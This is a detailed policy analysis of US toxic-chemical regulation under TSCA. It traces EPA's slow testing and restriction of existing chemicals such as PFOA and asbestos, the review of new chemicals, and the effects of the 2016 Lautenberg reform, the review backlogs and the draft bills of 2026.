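For most of this period, there was no binding national limit on PFOA. According to *EPA PFAS Timeline*, by the campaign group EWG, EPA persuaded DuPont, 3M and others in 2006 to phase out PFOA and PFOS voluntarily. By the end of 2015, American manufacturers had eliminated PFOA from their emissions and products. In 2016 EPA advised that drinking water should contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA and PFOS, about a fourteenth of DuPont's old guideline, but water suppliers did not have to follow the advice. EPA had also issued binding orders on drinking water, but only for the area around Washington Works.

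In spring 2024, EPA set the first binding national limits on PFOA and several other PFAS in drinking water. The length of the delay depends on what counts as the first evidence.

| First internal evidence | Year | Years until the limit (2024) | Years until water suppliers must comply (2029) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3M studies toxic effects in mice | 1954 | 70 | 75 |
| DuPont records C8 as "highly toxic when inhaled" | 1970 | 54 | 59 |
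| DuPont finds PFOA passing from mother to fetus | 1981 | 43 | 48 |

The middle row is the fairest measure of when a company knew that PFOA was seriously toxic, and it gives a delay of 54 years. The last row gives the most cautious figure, 43 years, because it starts from evidence that EPA says DuPont was legally required to report.

EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule*, issued in May 2026, would let water suppliers ask for two more years, until 2031, to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS. It would keep those limits, while a separate proposal would withdraw the limits for the other PFAS.

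The limit was set under the drinking-water law, which requires water suppliers to remove the chemical but does not restrict its manufacture. Another law, Superfund, can make polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, because EPA listed PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances in 2024. A federal appeals court upheld that listing in August 2026, according to *DC Circuit upholds EPA ‘forever chemicals’ Superfund rule* (Borst, 2026).

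## What EPA had to show before it could demand tests or set limits

The first national limit on PFOA came from the drinking-water law, although Congress had passed TSCA to control chemicals at their source. TSCA gave EPA two main powers over chemicals already on the market. EPA could order companies to test a chemical under section 4, and it could restrict or ban one under section 6. Before using either, it had to make formal findings and be ready to defend them in court.

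### Ordering a test

To order a test, EPA had to find that existing data were not enough to judge the chemical's effects and that testing was necessary. EPA could easily make those findings for most chemicals on the Inventory. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed.

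This last finding made the rule circular, because EPA needed evidence about a chemical before it could ask for more. To suspect a risk, it needed some sign that the chemical was toxic. To show large exposure, it needed to know how many people came into contact with the chemical, how, and for how long, and it had to estimate most of this. Industry representatives pointed out that EPA could first order companies to hand over whatever data they held, but that required a separate rule, which EPA officials told GAO in 2005 could take months or years to write.

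How easily EPA could order tests depended on how much evidence of risk the courts required first. The D.C. Circuit answered that question in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), a case about 2-ethylhexanoic acid (EHA), a liquid that factories use up entirely in making other products. A committee of federal scientists, set up under TSCA to nominate chemicals for testing, nominated EHA in May 1984. Studies suggested that EHA damaged the livers of laboratory animals and deformed their fetuses, and chemicals of similar structure had caused cancer. EPA was worried about some 400 workers who might get EHA on their skin. Manufacturers replied that the workers wore gloves, and paid a consultant to survey glove use. EPA ordered the tests anyway in November 1986, and the manufacturers sued, arguing that the agency had to show that an unreasonable risk was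 more likely than not.

The judges sided with EPA, holding that the agency needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting a risk and could infer exposure from how companies made and used the chemical. This made the rule less circular than its critics suggest, at least for a chemical like EHA, which scientists had already begun to study. But EPA had no basis for suspecting a risk from chemicals with no studies and no well-studied relatives, which were the ones that most needed testing.

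EPA could then fall back on exposure alone, as it did in its test rule for cumene, an industrial solvent and raw material. In 1990 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, broadly upheld the rule but rejected EPA's finding that cumene would reach water, according to ELR's case summary, *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990). EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Rules* notes that the court also sent the rule back for EPA to explain what counted as "substantial", a word Congress had left undefined.

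### How long it took, and how little it yielded

The last EHA results reached EPA in June 1988, four months before the court ruled that the agency had been entitled to them. The tests did find harmful effects. Including EPA's review, the whole process took 6.2 years, which was quick. GAO (1991) timed the 16 chemicals for which EPA had received and reviewed complete test data since 1976. They took 8 years on average:

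- 3.9 years from nomination to a test rule
- 2.1 years for the tests
- 2.1 years for EPA's review

EPA took 10.1 years to issue the rule for propylene oxide, and the test results arrived about ten weeks later. Companies must have done most of the testing while EPA was still working on the rule.

Seven of the 16 chemicals showed no harmful effects. EPA referred four to other agencies or to its other offices, planned or awaited more tests on four, and dropped one because it expected little exposure. By June 1991 EPA had not restricted any of the 16 under TSCA.

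Some of the delay had causes other than the law. In a 1990 audit, GAO found that EPA and the nominating committee had chosen less than 1% of the chemicals on the Inventory for testing, and that the programme had no overall objectives or strategy. Committee members often missed meetings. EPA had complete data on six chemicals but had not finished assessing any of them.

Test rules were also expensive to write. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) put the cost to EPA at between $68,500 and $234,000 each. Separate rules for the roughly 2,800 chemicals that companies made in the largest amounts would therefore have cost about $190 million to $655 million before anyone ran a test. Companies faced much larger costs for the testing itself, which gave them a reason to contest the rules. In *Shell Chemical Co v. Environmental Protection Agency*, four manufacturers challenged a rule whose tests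 EPA expected to cost $1.9 million to $2.8 million for a single chemical.

To save time, EPA negotiated voluntary testing agreements with companies from 1979 until 1984, when a federal court in New York ruled that it could not use them in place of rules. The court reasoned that by accepting an agreement, EPA showed that it believed tests were necessary, and TSCA then required it to start writing a rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. In 1986 EPA switched to formal consent agreements, which it considered enforceable. Testing under these usually began within a year, but only if the companies were willing.

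By 2005, EPA had issued test rules for 185 chemicals and signed consent agreements for about 60. It had formally decided not to require tests on another 250 or so, sometimes because companies or others had already supplied the data. Even if all of these count as successes, the total is under 500, or less than 1% of the chemicals that TSCA had grandfathered.

### The voluntary programme

In 1998 EPA bypassed section 4 by setting up a voluntary programme, the High Production Volume Challenge, with chemical companies and environmental groups. A company could "sponsor" a chemical by promising to provide the basic set of hazard data, and it could fill some gaps with a computer model's predictions instead of new tests. By 2007 companies had sponsored about 2,200 chemicals, over ten times as many as EPA had covered with test rules by 2005.

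The results came late and had gaps, some of them by design. About 300 chemicals still had no sponsor in 2005, and EPA officials told GAO that test rules were the only practical way to get data from unwilling companies. The programme based its fixed list on 1990 production, so it left out chemicals made in smaller amounts and those that became popular later. The basic data set included no long-term cancer tests. In 2005 EPA had not adopted a method for deciding which of the chemicals to examine first.

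The programme also did not change what EPA had to prove before it could restrict a chemical. A company that volunteered alarming data could keep selling the product until the agency had met the much higher standard of section 6.

### The asbestos ban

Section 6 let EPA act against a chemical that "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk. Congress did not define "unreasonable", but it told EPA to weigh a chemical's dangers against its benefits, the availability of substitutes and the economic effects of a rule. EPA also had to choose the "least burdensome" requirement that would protect people adequately. A court could throw out a rule that lacked "substantial evidence", a stricter test than courts apply to most federal regulations.

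EPA chose asbestos as its test case. Builders and carmakers used this heat-resistant mineral fibre in pipes, roofing and brakes. By the 1960s scientists widely agreed that it caused lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs).

EPA opened its case on asbestos in 1979. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, the agency held public hearings, and the record grew to 45,000 pages. EPA concluded that asbestos might cause cancer at any level of exposure. The final rule, *Asbestos* (1989), banned almost all asbestos products in stages ending in 1996. The agency estimated that the rule would prevent 202 deaths, or 148 if later deaths counted for less, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

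Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a Fifth Circuit panel threw out most of the ban. The judges objected to how EPA had justified the remedy. They did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous, and they accepted EPA's decisions to treat all types of asbestos alike and to use TSCA for a problem that cut across several industries.

The judges' main complaint was about the phrase "least burdensome". Section 6 listed the restrictions available to EPA, from a total ban, through limits on amounts or uses, to warning labels and record-keeping. According to the judges, EPA had to start with the mildest restriction, work out the costs and benefits of each one, and show that it would fail before moving to a stricter one. Instead, EPA had compared a full ban only with having no further rules. It did not calculate anything in between because it believed that no level of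 exposure was safe. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. The law's wording supports them, and so does its history, since the senator who sponsored the phrase had explained that he did not want to give EPA "unlimited authority".

The judges also faulted EPA for ignoring the dangers of substitutes. Water pipes could be made of PVC, for example, but PVC production involves vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated in a separate proceeding that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 deaths a year, while it expected the ban on asbestos pipe to prevent about three deaths in 13 years. An engineering study that EPA had commissioned also left unclear whether asbestos-free replacement brakes were safe on older cars, whose brakes were designed for asbestos.

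EPA had also mishandled the procedure. Where it had no measurements of workers' exposure, it used figures from similar jobs, and it announced this method only after the hearings had closed, so manufacturers had no chance to question the figures. For gaskets, the method raised the estimate of deaths prevented from about 7 to 32.

### The price of a life

The judges then went through EPA's figures product by product.

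| Product | Deaths prevented by 2000 | Cost of the ban | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Pipe | about 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| All products, including brakes | 148–202 | $450–800 million | $2.2–5.4 million |

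The last figure in the bottom row comes from dividing EPA's totals. The judges concentrated on the worst cases and did not mention an average. They declined to say how much spending was too much, but wrote that EPA's willingness to defend spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life showed that its economic review was "meaningless". In a footnote, they noted that over the same 13 years, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

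EPA's 1983 guidelines valued a life at between $400,000 and $7 million, according to *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild 2023), a legal history based on EPA's archives. The cost per life saved for the ban as a whole falls within that range, even before adjusting for inflation. Gaskets and paper are near the top of the range, and pipe, shingles and coatings are far above it. The judges had good reason to look at each product separately, because a worthwhile ban on brakes does not justify a wasteful one on shingles. But brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that EPA expected to prevent, and the judges wrote that they would have been "tempted to uphold" that part of the ban if the figures had been the only issue. They struck it down over the substitutes and the untried milder options.

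EPA's benefit figures were also too low, partly because it chose to count only deaths prevented by 2000, although asbestos diseases can take 10 to 40 years to appear. It treated any benefit after 2000 as an "unquantified benefit" and then relied on these benefits to justify the cost. Because EPA had declined to calculate them, the judges would not let it use them as a "trump card".

Rothschild argues that EPA could have passed the cost test with the data it had. The agency's estimate of benefits left out most people outside the asbestos industry, and its officials refused on principle to put a money value on lives. Using EPA's 1984 draft, which covered more deaths than the final rule, Rothschild adds the missing groups and values each life at $3.7 million. The benefits are then $7.5 billion and the costs $5.8 billion. At the higher discount rate that the White House budget office preferred,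 the costs exceed the benefits, $1.9 billion to $1.4 billion. A later estimate of the risk to city dwellers makes the benefits larger at either rate, but the National Academy of Sciences had warned that its figures were not "definitive estimates". The calculation also assumes that the ban would prevent all of these deaths, though asbestos already in buildings might have caused some of them. Rothschild makes a good case that EPA could have justified a ban on the riskiest products, but a weaker one for a ban on all asbestos products.

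The budget office had also hurt EPA's case for the asbestos ban. After heavy lobbying by the asbestos industry, it delayed the ban and made EPA refer asbestos to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator. OSHA's stricter limits of 1986 cut the number of deaths EPA could claim the ban would prevent from 2,279 to about 1,000.

### Why EPA did not try again

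The court had sent the rule back for reconsideration, so EPA could write a better one. Its general counsel, E. Donald Elliott, thought the judges only wanted some evidence that the agency had considered milder measures. Charles Elkins, who had run the toxics office, later said EPA had in fact studied the substitutes but "just hadn't written it well enough".

But Elkins had left the office, the remaining staff were demoralised, and EPA's political appointees preferred voluntary agreements because companies were already giving up asbestos. In 1994 EPA officials told GAO that the ruling would require a cost-benefit analysis for every use of a chemical, possibly a hundred or more, and that they probably would not attempt another broad ban. Rothschild considers this explanation a convenient excuse, since EPA's own economic guidelines would have supported comparing just a few alternatives. Whether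 the obstacle was the ruling or EPA's reading of it, the agency restricted no other existing chemical under section 6 before Congress dropped the "least burdensome" wording in 2016.

### Five restrictions, or one

GAO counted nine chemicals that EPA had regulated under section 6 by 1994. Four were new chemicals for metalworking fluids, and the other five were existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. Other accounts credit the old law with a single lasting rule. Both can be right, because the rules for the five existing chemicals did not all last.

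| Chemical | What EPA did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| PCBs (insulating fluids in electrical equipment) | Carried out a ban that Congress had written into TSCA | Still in force |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | Banned most use in aerosol sprays, 1978 | Clean Air Act rules replaced it |
| Dioxin | Controlled disposal of contaminated waste, 1980 | Hazardous waste rules replaced it |
| Asbestos | Banned almost all products, 1989 | Court struck down most of it, 1991 |
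| Hexavalent chromium | Banned it in the cooling towers of air-conditioning systems, 1990 | Still in force |

Chromium is the only chemical that EPA restricted under section 6 on its own initiative with a rule that survived intact. The court upheld part of the asbestos rule, letting EPA ban both new uses of asbestos and asbestos products that companies had stopped making by July 1989.

In 2005, GAO misdated the court's ruling when it wrote that EPA had used its power once "since the court's 1989 decision", referring to the chromium rule. EPA issued its ban in 1989, and the court ruled in 1991. The chromium rule came before the ruling, and in the 25 years after the ruling EPA issued no restrictions under that power.

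### In defence of the old law

The number of section 6 rules understates how much regulators controlled existing chemicals. Under section 9 of TSCA, EPA was generally meant to use other laws where they could deal with a risk, and many of those laws did. OSHA had cut the legal limit for asbestos in workplace air from 12 fibres per cubic centimetre in 1971 to 0.2 by the time of the ruling. The consumer safety regulator had banned some asbestos patching compounds. Without issuing a rule, EPA also persuaded manufacturers to take asbestos out of hair dryers. By the early 1980s, Americans were using less than a third as much asbestos as in 1973.

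This defence is good for well-known hazards, which other regulators were already watching, but weaker for the rest, because an agency does not limit a chemical in air or water without some reason to think it harmful. The other laws also tended to apply late in a chemical's life. GAO pointed out that regulators could use them to limit releases and some exposures but not to stop production. OSHA's limits did not protect the general public, and nearly two-thirds of the exposed workers were in workplaces too small for OSHA to inspect.

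Requiring EPA to examine substitutes also made sense, because banning a carcinogen may save nobody if people switch to another one. But a regulator cannot compare two chemicals if one has no test data, so the more thoroughly EPA had to consider alternatives, the more it was hindered by how little evidence section 4 had produced about them.

### The presumption or the standard of proof

Section 4 and EPA's slow use of it were greater obstacles to limiting most grandfathered chemicals than the standard of proof in section 6. By 2005 EPA had reviewed only about 2% of the chemicals that TSCA grandfathered. For nearly all the others it never got as far as deciding on a limit, so a lower standard would have made little difference. Critics usually cite asbestos to show that the standard was too high, but asbestos was unusual because EPA had a hundred studies of it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests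 that EPA could have ordered more tests than it did, though the ruling came twelve years after TSCA passed.

The presumption of safety did harm because delay did not hurt sellers. Companies could keep selling asbestos products during the ten years EPA spent on its rule. Industry lobbyists at the budget office succeeded because they only had to prevent a decision. If companies had needed approval to keep selling, the delay would have hurt them and given them a reason to produce evidence quickly.

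A presumption of safety need not last, however, if a regulator can easily order tests. The voluntary programme showed that companies could supply basic data on thousands of chemicals within about a decade. Better data would probably not have shown most of them to be harmful. Seven out of 16 chemicals showed no sign of harm in tests EPA required, even though federal scientists had picked them as priorities for testing. For chemicals like those seven, testing would have replaced the presumption with evidence, and EPA could have turned to the others.

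## How new chemicals entered the market without data

EPA's one strong power under the old TSCA was to stop a new chemical before any business depended on it. But until 2016, the company did not have to test the chemical first, and EPA did not have to reach any conclusion about it.

### The notice and the clock

Section 5 of TSCA requires a company to send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The company describes the chemical and its production process, and estimates how much it will make, how customers will use the chemical, and how much will reach people and the environment. It must submit any test data it holds and describe any other data it could reasonably find, but it does not have to produce new data.

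Under the original act, a company could start production if EPA had not acted by the end of the 90 days. The chemical then joined the Inventory.

EPA could not hold a new chemical back for lack of data alone. It also had to make almost the same findings on risk or exposure that it needed to order tests on an existing chemical. EPA got little testing of existing chemicals under that standard but got more from companies with new ones, probably because it could issue an order instead of writing a rule, and because a company waiting to start selling had a reason to settle. In a consent order, for example, the company might accept limits on the chemical's use until it had done certain tests.

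Companies sent EPA 40,151 of these notices between 1979 and June 2016, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. EPA issued 1,729 consent orders and 1,557 "significant new use" rules, which require companies to notify EPA before they use a chemical in certain new ways. Companies withdrew 2,082 notices in the face of EPA action. If none of these overlap, EPA intervened on more than 5,000 notices, about 13% of the total. Over roughly the same period, it used section 6 on only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

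### Notices without tests

In 2005 GAO reported EPA's estimate that most notices included no test data and only about 15% included health or safety data. In 2009 GAO repeated the 15% figure and added that EPA did not often use its power to require more data.

Companies had good commercial reasons not to test. Some tests took more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and many of the chemicals never went on sale. By 2005 EPA had reviewed more than 40,000 submissions, but companies had started making only about 20,000 of the chemicals. A company with no test results also had nothing to disclose, as with section 8(e). Outsiders could seldom check, because about 95% of notices contained information the company claimed as confidential.

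### Judging a chemical by its relatives

Because EPA had 90 days and usually no test data, its staff looked for already tested chemicals with a similar molecular structure and used computer models to predict how the new chemical would behave. This method is called structure–activity relationship analysis. EPA screened notices using these predictions and the company's own estimates of volume and use, and only about 20% went on to a detailed review.

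EPA's predictions were better for some properties than for others. In 1993 EPA and the EU compared them with test results that companies had submitted under European rules. EPA's methods were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment but worse at identifying those that break down readily, because its model predicted whether a chemical would eventually break down, not whether it would do so quickly. In 2001 the manufacturer PPG Industries checked the models on polymers and found them highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for effects on algae growth.

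GAO identified predictions of general health effects as a weak point, because they depend on finding a suitably similar chemical that someone has tested. EPA officials acknowledged that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory purposes. They defended the models as cautious screening tools that would more often flag a harmless chemical than clear a harmful one. That may be right, but EPA had only limited validation studies to support it. Wrongly cleared chemicals are also harder to discover, because a cleared chemical went on sale and its maker had no duty to test it, while a flagged one might be tested.

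This method also carried gaps in knowledge about old chemicals over to new ones, because it relied on test results from similar chemicals, and most industrial chemicals had few. TSCA made the shortage worse by not routinely requiring companies to submit tests showing that a chemical was harmless, which EPA wanted for improving its models. The law's secrecy rules also stopped EPA from sharing confidential company data with foreign governments that were helping to validate such models.

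EPA could predict a chemical's toxicity correctly and still misjudge its risk, because the exposure figures were only forecasts. Once production began, a company could make far more than it had estimated, or sell the chemical for other purposes, without telling EPA. EPA could prevent this only with a significant new use rule, which it wrote for a small percentage of new chemicals.

### What changed in 2016

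Before the Lautenberg Act, a company could make a new chemical if EPA did not object. Now EPA must first make a finding about the chemical's risk and impose any restrictions that the finding requires. EPA can find that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, may present one, or is not likely to. It can also find that production and exposure will be substantial, or that it has too little information to judge. Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026) point out in *What the "New TSCA" Has Accomplished* that missing information is therefore now enough reason to restrict a chemical. However, Congress did not list a minimum set of tests that every notice must contain.

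By 3 February 2026, EPA had restricted 1,087 new chemicals and barred 23, and companies had withdrawn 491 notices. These three groups made up 66% of the notices EPA had completed. Marrapese and colleagues, lawyers at a Washington firm, incorrectly describe this as 66% of all notices submitted since 2016. In EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, which run to April 2025, the three groups make up 66% of the 2,267 completed notices but 55% of the 2,694 received.

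The 66% doesn't measure how many new chemicals are dangerous, because EPA may have restricted a chemical for lack of data, and companies can withdraw a notice for commercial reasons. The Fifth Circuit struck down nine of the 23 bans in March 2024. The figure also leaves out exemptions, which make up more than half of applications. Most are for chemicals that a company will make in amounts of 10,000 kilograms a year or less, and they get a shorter review. EPA granted 79% of the exemption requests it completed.

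The share of notices that EPA cleared without restrictions has also varied widely under the same law.

| Fiscal year | Notices completed | Cleared without restrictions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 485 | 80 | 16% |
| 2018 | 262 | 42 | 16% |
| 2019 | 402 | 267 | 66% |
| 2020 | 319 | 177 | 55% |
| 2021 | 184 | 79 | 43% |
| 2022 | 147 | 34 | 23% |
| 2023 | 145 | 20 | 14% |
| 2024 | 216 | 40 | 19% |

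Most of the swing probably comes from how officials read the law, since new chemicals are unlikely to have become so much safer in 2019 and so much more dangerous by 2023. Bergeson and Engler (2026), whose firm advises chemical companies, complain in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that four administrations have interpreted the law in widely differing ways. They say 85% of new chemicals now face some restriction, compared with about 24% before 2016. The 85% is well above the figure in EPA's table for the whole period, perhaps because EPA can clear a chemical and still write a significant new use rule for it.

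### Waiting for an answer

Before 2016, a company that filed a notice knew when its wait would end. From 2017 to 2022, EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). Depending on the year, between 53% and 90% took more than 180 days. A tenth of the notices EPA received in 2018 were still open in May 2022. EPA does not regard these delays as missed deadlines because the company had almost always agreed to pause the review period.

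The delays have continued. On 28 May 2026, EPA was reviewing 453 new chemicals, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year. Bergeson and Engler put the average review at 512 days. They also say that EPA decided about 185 notices a year from 2017 to 2024, compared with more than 700 before the reform, but most of the earlier decisions were to drop the case.

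Reviews of new chemicals are delayed mainly because EPA must now reach a finding on every notice, up from about one in five. EPA estimates that this increased its workload fivefold, yet its funding stayed roughly level for the first six years. In June 2022, the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors. Companies cause some of the delay too, because EPA often has to redo an assessment when they send information late. In April 2025, 136 of the 427 pending notices were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

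Under the new rule, sellers lose money when there is a delay, which should encourage them to produce evidence. But Bergeson and Engler say that EPA restricts every new chemical it does not consider "low hazard", whatever other data the company has. If they are right, a company has little reason to pay for studies of a moderately hazardous chemical, because EPA would restrict it even if the results were good.

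### The 2026 draft bills

Both chambers of Congress released draft bills in early 2026. The House draft would make EPA explain any review that took longer than 90 days and require it to find that an unreasonable risk was "more likely than not". The D.C. Circuit rejected the same test when manufacturers asked for it in the case about the chemical EHA. EPA could rarely meet this test for a chemical with no data, so the test could bring back much of the old presumption unless missing information remained a separate ground for action.

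Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) describes the Senate draft as narrower. The draft would sort new chemicals into four tiers, let accredited outside assessors do part of the review, and set consequences if EPA fails to act in time. It would also create a route for some substances made in amounts under 500 kilograms a year. The committee behind the draft says the current process discourages new chemicals. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

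As the midterm elections approached, Congress postponed the amendments and extended EPA's power to charge companies fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). Congress may still renew the fees this year, but Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks bigger changes are unlikely before the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

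### How a strict gate protects what is already inside

Economists have long warned about rules that are strict for newcomers and lenient for incumbents. In a 2006 article, the Harvard economist Robert Stavins analysed these rules as "vintage-differentiated regulation" and explained why lawmakers like them. Building pollution controls into a new factory is usually cheaper than adding them to an old one, changing the rules for people who have already invested seems unfair, and existing firms can lobby while future ones cannot. But strict rules for new plants also make it more profitable to keep old ones running. If the old ones are dirtier, pollution can end up higher than with no rule at all. In 2007 the law professors Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz argued that the US Clean Air Act gave owners a reason to keep old power plants in service by largely exempting them from the limits on new ones.

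The effect of required tests on a new chemical depends on how much of it the maker expects to sell. Suppose a new solvent needs $300,000 of tests and the old one needs none. If the maker expects to sell a million kilograms, the tests add 30 cents to the cost of each kilogram. If it expects to sell 10,000 kilograms, they add $30, and customers will probably stay with the old solvent. A long review adds to the cost because the maker earns nothing from the new solvent while it waits.

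Whether this harms anyone depends on which solvent is more toxic. Stavins's argument is strongest for power plants and cars, where newer models are generally cleaner and engineers can measure the difference. A new molecule is not necessarily less toxic than an old one, and often nobody can compare them because neither has data.

The evidence from chemicals is mostly about how companies behave. Before REACH, the EU required strict testing only for new substances, which the European Commission acknowledged steered firms towards existing ones. In the United States, companies filed 589 premanufacture notices in fiscal year 2015 and 167 in 2024. The steepest fall, from 371 to 178, came in 2019, when EPA was clearing most notices without restrictions, so long waits may have deterred companies more than restrictions did. Bergeson and Engler also say that firms now prefer to launch new chemicals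 in the EU, even though it requires tests up front. If so, uncertainty about the length and outcome of a review deters companies more than the cost of testing.

There is much less evidence that the older chemicals protected by slow reviews are worse. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace, so slow reviews prolong exposure to the older ones. GAO reported this claim without testing it, and the industry had an interest in faster approvals. An environmental group replied that companies could shorten the delays by submitting complete information, and that speed is the wrong measure for a law meant to ensure a thorough check before sale. Some new chemicals do have a clear advantage. In 2022, for example, EPA began to streamline its reviews of biofuels that could replace higher-emission fuels.

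The 2016 reform probably strengthened the bias towards old chemicals. Before the reform, EPA dropped four in five notices, and new chemicals faced a short wait and usually no conditions, so being on the Inventory was only a small advantage. Now a new chemical may wait more than a year and come out with restrictions, while most of its older competitors stay on sale without a review. Reviewing the old chemicals would reduce this bias and show whether the old or the new ones are safer. Relaxing the rules for new chemicals would also reduce it, but would let more untested products onto the market.

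## What the 2016 reform changed, and how fast the backlog is shrinking

Until 2016, EPA could leave an existing chemical unexamined indefinitely without breaking any rule. The Lautenberg Act, which became law on 22 June that year, requires the agency to pick existing chemicals for review, decide whether each one presents an unreasonable risk, and restrict those that do, with a deadline for each step.

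### Prioritise, evaluate, restrict

EPA first sorts chemicals into high and low priority, a step that must take between nine months and a year. Under section 6 of TSCA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a chemical is high priority if it "may present an unreasonable risk" because of a potential hazard and a potential route of exposure. EPA can label a chemical low priority only if it has enough information to establish that the chemical does not meet this description. If EPA has required new data and still lacks enough information after a three-month extension, it must label the chemical high priority.

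The 2016 reform reversed the 1976 rule for any chemical that EPA picks, because missing data now lead to a review. A chemical that EPA has not picked stays on sale as before, and the law sets no deadline for picking it.

A high-priority chemical goes straight into a risk evaluation, which EPA must finish within three years, or three and a half with an extension. EPA assesses the chemical's hazards and people's exposure to it under its "conditions of use", the ways companies and customers make, use and dispose of it, including ways EPA can reasonably foresee. Under the old law, EPA had to weigh a chemical's dangers against its benefits before it could call a risk unreasonable, so a valuable chemical could avoid that finding where a less useful one with the same dangers would not. The reform bars EPA from considering costs during the evaluation, though it still does not define "unreasonable".

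If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it has one year to propose a rule and two years to finish it. Congress deleted the phrase "least burdensome", the requirement that the asbestos ban had failed to meet in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. EPA must now restrict a chemical "to the extent necessary" for it no longer to present the unreasonable risk. At this stage, EPA must also consider costs. It has to publish the costs and benefits of its rule and of at least one alternative, consider whether feasible substitutes will be available, and take all this into account as far as practicable. That is much less work than estimating the costs of every milder option. EPA can also exempt a critical use for a limited time if no feasible safer alternative exists.

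The law allows five years from the start of an evaluation to the final rule, or seven if every extension is used. Companies may then get up to five more years before they have to start complying.

The act also required EPA to begin evaluating ten chemicals within 180 days. By December 2019, it had to have at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation and at least 20 labelled low priority. Each time EPA finishes an evaluation, it must designate at least one new high-priority chemical, so the number under way should not fall below 20. At least half of the chemicals under evaluation must come from the Work Plan, a list of 90 chemicals that EPA drew up in 2014.

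### Tests by order, and fees

EPA used to need a separate rule for every set of tests, and each rule often took years. The testing section of the U.S. Code now lets it issue an order instead. EPA also no longer needs evidence of danger or heavy exposure before it can require tests. If it lacks the data to set a chemical's priority, it only has to determine that the information is necessary. Marrapese and colleagues, a group of Washington lawyers, report that EPA has issued test orders for many of the chemicals now under review.

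Congress did not, however, require basic data on every chemical. EPA may order tests to help it prioritise chemicals, but it may not use that power to set a general minimum data requirement, and it has only 90 days after receiving the results to decide a chemical's priority. The orders therefore provide data on chemicals EPA has already chosen to examine, but not on the rest of the Inventory.

The act made companies pay more of the programme's cost. EPA may collect fees up to a ceiling of $25 million a year, which it can adjust, and manufacturers that ask EPA to evaluate their own chemical generally pay the full cost of that evaluation in addition. A company might ask because a federal decision usually stops states from setting different rules. Fee income has proved unreliable. By the middle of 2026, EPA had lost the chance to charge the makers of five chemicals before its authority to collect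 fees was due to expire, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*. Congress then passed a short extension, which runs out on 11 December.

### Ten years of results

The first ten chemicals were asbestos, the flame retardant HBCD, Pigment Violet 29, and seven solvents: methylene chloride, trichloroethylene (TCE), perchloroethylene (PCE), carbon tetrachloride, 1-bromopropane, NMP and 1,4-dioxane. By spring 2026, EPA had used section 6(a), its general power to restrict chemicals, to issue final rules for five of them: asbestos, methylene chloride, TCE, PCE and carbon tetrachloride. Three more final rules were due in 2026, including one on 1-bromopropane, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*.

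EPA regulated another five chemicals without a risk evaluation, under Section 6(h). That section covers chemicals that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, meaning that they last in the environment, build up in living things and do harm. For a small group of these on the Work Plan, Congress told EPA to go straight to reducing exposure as far as practicable. EPA finished all five rules by January 2021, about four and a half years after the act. It issued the first full rule for a chemical that had gone through an evaluation, asbestos, in March 2024.

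The full route can be slow even for a chemical that scientists know well. TCE is a degreasing solvent that causes cancer in people and can damage the hearts of unborn children, and nearly 70,000 Americans work with or near it. According to the New York Attorney General's *Brief for States of New York, California* (2026), which 18 states and the District of Columbia filed in August, EPA named TCE for evaluation in December 2016, completed the evaluation in November 2020, revised it in January 2023, proposed a rule that October and issued the final rule in December 2024. The process took eight years, one more than the law allows with every extension.

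EPA had tried a quicker approach. In 2014 it identified risks from particular uses of TCE, such as aerosol degreasing and spot cleaning, and in 2016 it proposed to restrict those uses. It withdrew the proposal in January 2021 so that a single rule could cover all uses of TCE. As written, the final rule is far more protective, banning 52 of TCE's 54 uses, but people kept degreasing and spot cleaning with TCE for eight years after EPA first proposed restrictions.

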